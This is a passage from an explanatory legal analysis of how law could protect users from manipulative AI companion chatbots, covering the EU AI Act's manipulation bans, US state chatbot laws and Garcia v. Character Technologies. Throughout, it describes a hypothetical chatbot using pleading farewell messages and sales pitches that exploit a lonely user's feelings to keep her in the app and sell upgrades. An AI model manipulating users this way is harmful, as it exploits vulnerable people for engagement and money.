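Jana's best evidence under Shany's right against manipulation would be the farewell messages, the pleading in March and the sales pitch in May. They exploited her loneliness, which the right forbids. The company would answer that nobody wrote the messages, so it did not manipulate her purposefully. She could reply that its engineers knew from their tests what effect the messages had and kept using them.

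The company would also argue that she had agreed to talk to an AI as if it were a companion. She had, but the terms did not disclose that the chatbot's affection served to keep her in the app and sell her a more expensive plan. Her case is stronger if the court considers the whole year, including the weeks without sleep and the estrangement from her sister, because the €20 subscription alone might seem like the sort of trivial harm Shany would excuse.

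Her other complaints would be weaker. Advising her to turn down a promotion is manipulation only if the chatbot did it to keep her dependent, and she has no evidence of that. The voting advice would not count as manipulation here, just as it would not under freedom of thought.

Her remedy would depend on the kind of law that contained the right. In the soft-law form Shany proposes for now, it would give her no claim, though she could cite it to persuade a judge to read consumer law more generously. If her parliament made it a statute binding companies and adopted his suggestion to reverse the burden of proof, the company would have to show that its tactics had not caused her losses. She could then reasonably expect to recover the €160 and some compensation for her distress directly from the company, without going to Strasbourg.

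## Regulation without new rights

Instead of writing Shany's right against manipulation into a statute, a parliament could forbid the manipulation itself, as it forbids the sale of dangerous toys. The ban would protect the same interest, but a regulator would usually enforce it. The EU and more than a dozen US states have already taken this approach with AI.

### The AI Act's two manipulation bans

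Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI for certain practices. The first two bans, in Article 5(1)(a) and (b), concern manipulation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, including to foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU. The main guide to interpreting them is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published two days later. The guidelines are not binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts may interpret the bans differently.

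Article 5(1)(a) applies only to systems that use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique, terms the Act does not define. The Commission takes subliminal techniques to be those that people cannot consciously perceive, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice, and deceptive ones to involve false or misleading information. Manipulative techniques undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. The word "purposefully" seems to require a person with a purpose, which was also a weakness of Shany's draft. The Commission reads it more broadly, so a system that learned manipulation from its training data or from human feedback can violate the ban even though nobody intended it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* supports this reading. The company does not violate the ban if the manipulation was incidental and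 it took suitable precautions against serious harm.

The technique must also aim at, or result in, a material distortion of someone's behaviour. The Commission borrows its test for this from EU consumer law, under which a practice qualifies if it could change what an average consumer decides. If the manipulation is highly personalised, authorities can consider the particular user instead, which suits chatbots because each user has a different conversation.

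The distortion must come from appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, and must lead to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This requirement separates manipulation from lawful persuasion. The ban also covers techniques that people recognise but cannot resist.

The decision must then cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the victim can be someone other than the user. The Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up. A company is responsible only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, so it is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events elsewhere in her life.

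Two of the Commission's examples concern companion apps. The first app, which illustrates the harm the ban targets, imitates human emotion in a way that makes users dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide. The second is also human-like and engaging, but it is lawful because it uses no manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Many commercial apps probably fall between the two, where the examples give little help. A legal clinic at Sciences Po in Paris tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI for *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report with BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The clinic found Article 5 of limited use against companion apps, partly because it is very unclear which practices it prohibits.

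Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. A practice can violate it without impairing anyone's decisions, since the Commission assumes that these people are already less able to protect themselves. For example, a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively could violate it. Loneliness does not count as a specific situation, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a). Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys argue that fixed categories fit companion chatbots badly, because some vulnerabilities emerge only during the user's relationship with the chatbot.

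These elements largely avoid the threshold problem that has held back freedom of thought. Ordinary adverts rarely cause significant harm, so they stay lawful without anyone having to define "thought". But manipulation that causes moderate harm also stays lawful under the Act. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

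### Enforcement so far

No sanction under either ban appears to have become public by early December 2026, but there has been little time for one. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing Article 5 applied only from 2 August 2026, and in May member states were still designating the responsible authorities. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission gained in August, including those to demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks.

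In October, the Act faced its first enforcement test, over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. National authorities will handle many of the other cases, and researchers worry that this may make enforcement uneven (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

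The Commission's May report also considered whether to extend the list of bans. People who responded to its consultation repeatedly raised AI companions and addictive design. The Commission concluded that the existing bans already covered the most harmful cases and promised to monitor the rest. Most member states thought it too early to change the list. The EU has no law specific to companions (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, for the European Parliament's research service). A company whose app falls outside the bans mainly has to tell users they are talking to an AI and obey general consumer, data protection and platform law.

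### Jana's complaint under the AI Act

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains where. Jana would complain to the Commission's AI Office if the company had built the chatbot on its own AI model, and normally to a national authority if it had used another firm's model. She should expect to give her name either way.

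Article 5(1)(b) would not help her, because she is 38, has no disability and is merely lonely. Under Article 5(1)(a), the technique is her strongest point. The pleading and guilt exploited her loneliness, and the company could hardly call the messages incidental when its engineers knew from tests that the messages kept users in the app. The tests are also good evidence that the messages could change what people do. It is less clear that her ability to decide was appreciably impaired. She knew the price of the paid tier, but not what the company knew about the messages' effect on users like her.

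Jana's case is weakest on harm. She lost €160, far less than the $10,000 that a man described in Figueroa (2026) spent on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. Her weeks of bad sleep are the kind of short-term, reversible effect that the Commission considers less significant. An authority could add her estrangement from her sister and her trouble making decisions. It could also consider harm to other users, because the ban covers harm that the system is reasonably likely to do to any user. Evidence that the same messages had made other users seriously ill might be enough.

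The voting advice would probably be lawful. The Commission does not normally treat an occasional false answer as a deceptive technique if the company has warned users and built in safeguards, though it is stricter about systems used in elections. Significant harm to any one voter would also be hard to show.

If the authority agreed with Jana, it could fine the company and order it to change the app, but none of the fine would go to her. To recover the €160, she would do better to rely on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 EU consumer law that bans misleading and aggressive selling and does not require significant harm. Since 2022, consumers harmed by such practices have been entitled to remedies that include compensation and ending the contract. The directive fits a sales pitch made during an intimate conversation fairly well, and a national court could decide the claim without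 considering whether anyone had interfered with Jana's thoughts.

The EU's new directive on defective products may cover the sleeplessness if a doctor diagnoses a psychological injury. It treats software as a product, and claimants do not have to prove fault. However, it applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

### State chatbot laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on chatbots, so the states have acted first. *AI Chatbots* (2026), from JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states that year. Governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July.

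New York legislated first, in 2025. Companies that run AI companions there must make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also remind users, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a human. The law protects adults as well as children, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

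California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They must disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Users the company knows are minors get more protection, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material.

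Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets an injured person sue. She can claim her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as legal fees and a court order to stop the violation. This is effectively a statutory right, since the company owes her a defined duty and she has a remedy if it fails. However, the duties do not cover manipulation, so the farewell messages would not violate SB 243 if Jana lived in California. An early draft would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging heavier use, but legislators removed this. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry obtained further changes, such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

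Several of the 2026 laws follow California's. They typically require a reminder that the chatbot is not human, a crisis protocol and annual safety reports, and they bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Ten of the 16 have specific provisions for minors. One reason is a White House executive order that discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety. Some states go further than California to protect minors by limiting manipulative design and unpredictable rewards.

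The usual enforcer is the state attorney general, whose office is often understaffed and has many other consumer problems to handle. No technical agency exists to clarify phrases such as "reasonable efforts". One of two bills Virginia considered in 2026 would have let harmed users sue for their losses, with punitive damages if the violation was wilful or reckless.

The JCOTS analysts found no good reason to limit protection to minors or to apps sold as companions, because harm to adults is also documented and people confide in general-purpose chatbots too. They recommend a "friction-free exit" for all users, break reminders every two hours, and a default version that flatters less and does not imitate empathy. Adults could change the default. These proposals turn the exit option and friction by default into ordinary product rules. They also accommodate most of Bye and Kuhlmann's objections,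 since people who want a companion could still have one. The analysts concede that there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. They recommend legislating anyway and requiring companies to report risks and incidents, so that lawmakers can correct the rules later.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Americans can also sue under the general law on defective products and negligence. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, arguing that the app was dangerously designed and that the company had failed to warn users.

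Character Technologies asked the federal court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and users' right to receive them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a language model's output is speech. She also allowed the product-liability claims to continue insofar as they concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas expressed in it.

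In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling on speech. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

Her distinction between a defect and an idea helps with some harms more than others. A missing age check or a hidden delete button is plainly a design issue. A message that says "please don't go" is both a design choice and speech, and a company would call a ban on it censorship. JCOTS reports the same debate about the new state laws and advises legislators to target design features instead of content. Jana's farewell messages would be hard to classify under that advice, unless a court treated them as misleading commercial speech.

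States have brought their own cases under existing law. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 over allegedly addictive design aimed at minors. Pennsylvania sued it in May over a chatbot named Emilie that presented itself as a psychiatrist, and Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly exaggerating ChatGPT's clinical expertise. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argues that regulators do not need to wait for chatbot statutes, because they can already act against unfair and deceptive practices. It also promotes a model bill with clear rules on companies' liability for injuries.

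### Neural data laws

In the United States, the closest equivalent to neurorights is a set of short amendments to privacy statutes. The Neurorights Foundation campaigned for the first two.

| State | What the law covers | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if the company uses or means to use them to identify someone | Obtain consent first |
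| California (2024) | Measurements of either system, but nothing inferred from other kinds of information | Let people limit how the company uses the data |
| Montana (2025) | Measurements of either system, under the state's genetic privacy law | Obtain express consent first |
| Connecticut (2025) | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Obtain consent first |

Public officials enforce these laws, and people generally cannot sue over misuse of their neural data. Even so, the statutes specify what companies must do, which Chile's constitutional amendment left to a later law. For example, a company selling an EEG headband in Connecticut needs consent before it processes a customer's readings.

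The definitions leave gaps. Colorado's, for example, might not cover a company that used brain readings only to guess moods and never to identify anyone. Like most of the proposed neurorights, these laws would help Girardi against Emotiv but not Jana against her companion app.

### What a background right adds

A statute can specify a company's duty as precisely as "every three hours", and an inspector can enforce it before anyone is hurt. A constitution or treaty is unlikely to be that detailed. However, most chatbot statutes cover suicide, sexual content and children, and do not protect an adult who gradually stops thinking for herself or an electorate whose opinions shift slightly.

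Regulation can address diffuse harm if legislators design it to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, whether or not anyone has identified a victim. Legislators could impose a similar duty on providers of the largest chatbots.

Statutes are also easy to change. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and lawmakers adopted them the following July. The amendments banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without consent, effective 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). They also postponed duties on high-risk systems until at least December 2027. In the US, a federal bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require break reminders for minors but also stop states from passing laws on the same matters.

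A right in a constitution or treaty gives legislators a reason to act, and positive obligations can require them to. The AI Act's bans already rely on such rights. The Commission grounds the bans in human dignity under the EU Charter and expects authorities to interpret them in line with the Charter.

A background right also limits repeal. A European government that abolished every remedy for psychological harm by chatbots would risk a judgment like *X and Y v. the Netherlands*, in which the gap in the law was the violation. The right protects only a minimum, though, so Parliament could still weaken the reminders or lengthen the deadlines without violating anyone's rights.

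A legal right has the most practical benefit when regulators do nothing. The AI Act lets Jana complain but does not guarantee that anyone will act against the company. If the authority ignored her for two years, she could argue in court that the state had failed to protect her private life. She would still have to show serious harm, and a more specific right against manipulation might help her there.

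American users lack this support because of the state action doctrine, while companies can invoke free speech and, in Montana, a statutory right to compute. A company can therefore ask a federal court to strike down a chatbot law, but a user has no comparable constitutional argument for keeping it.
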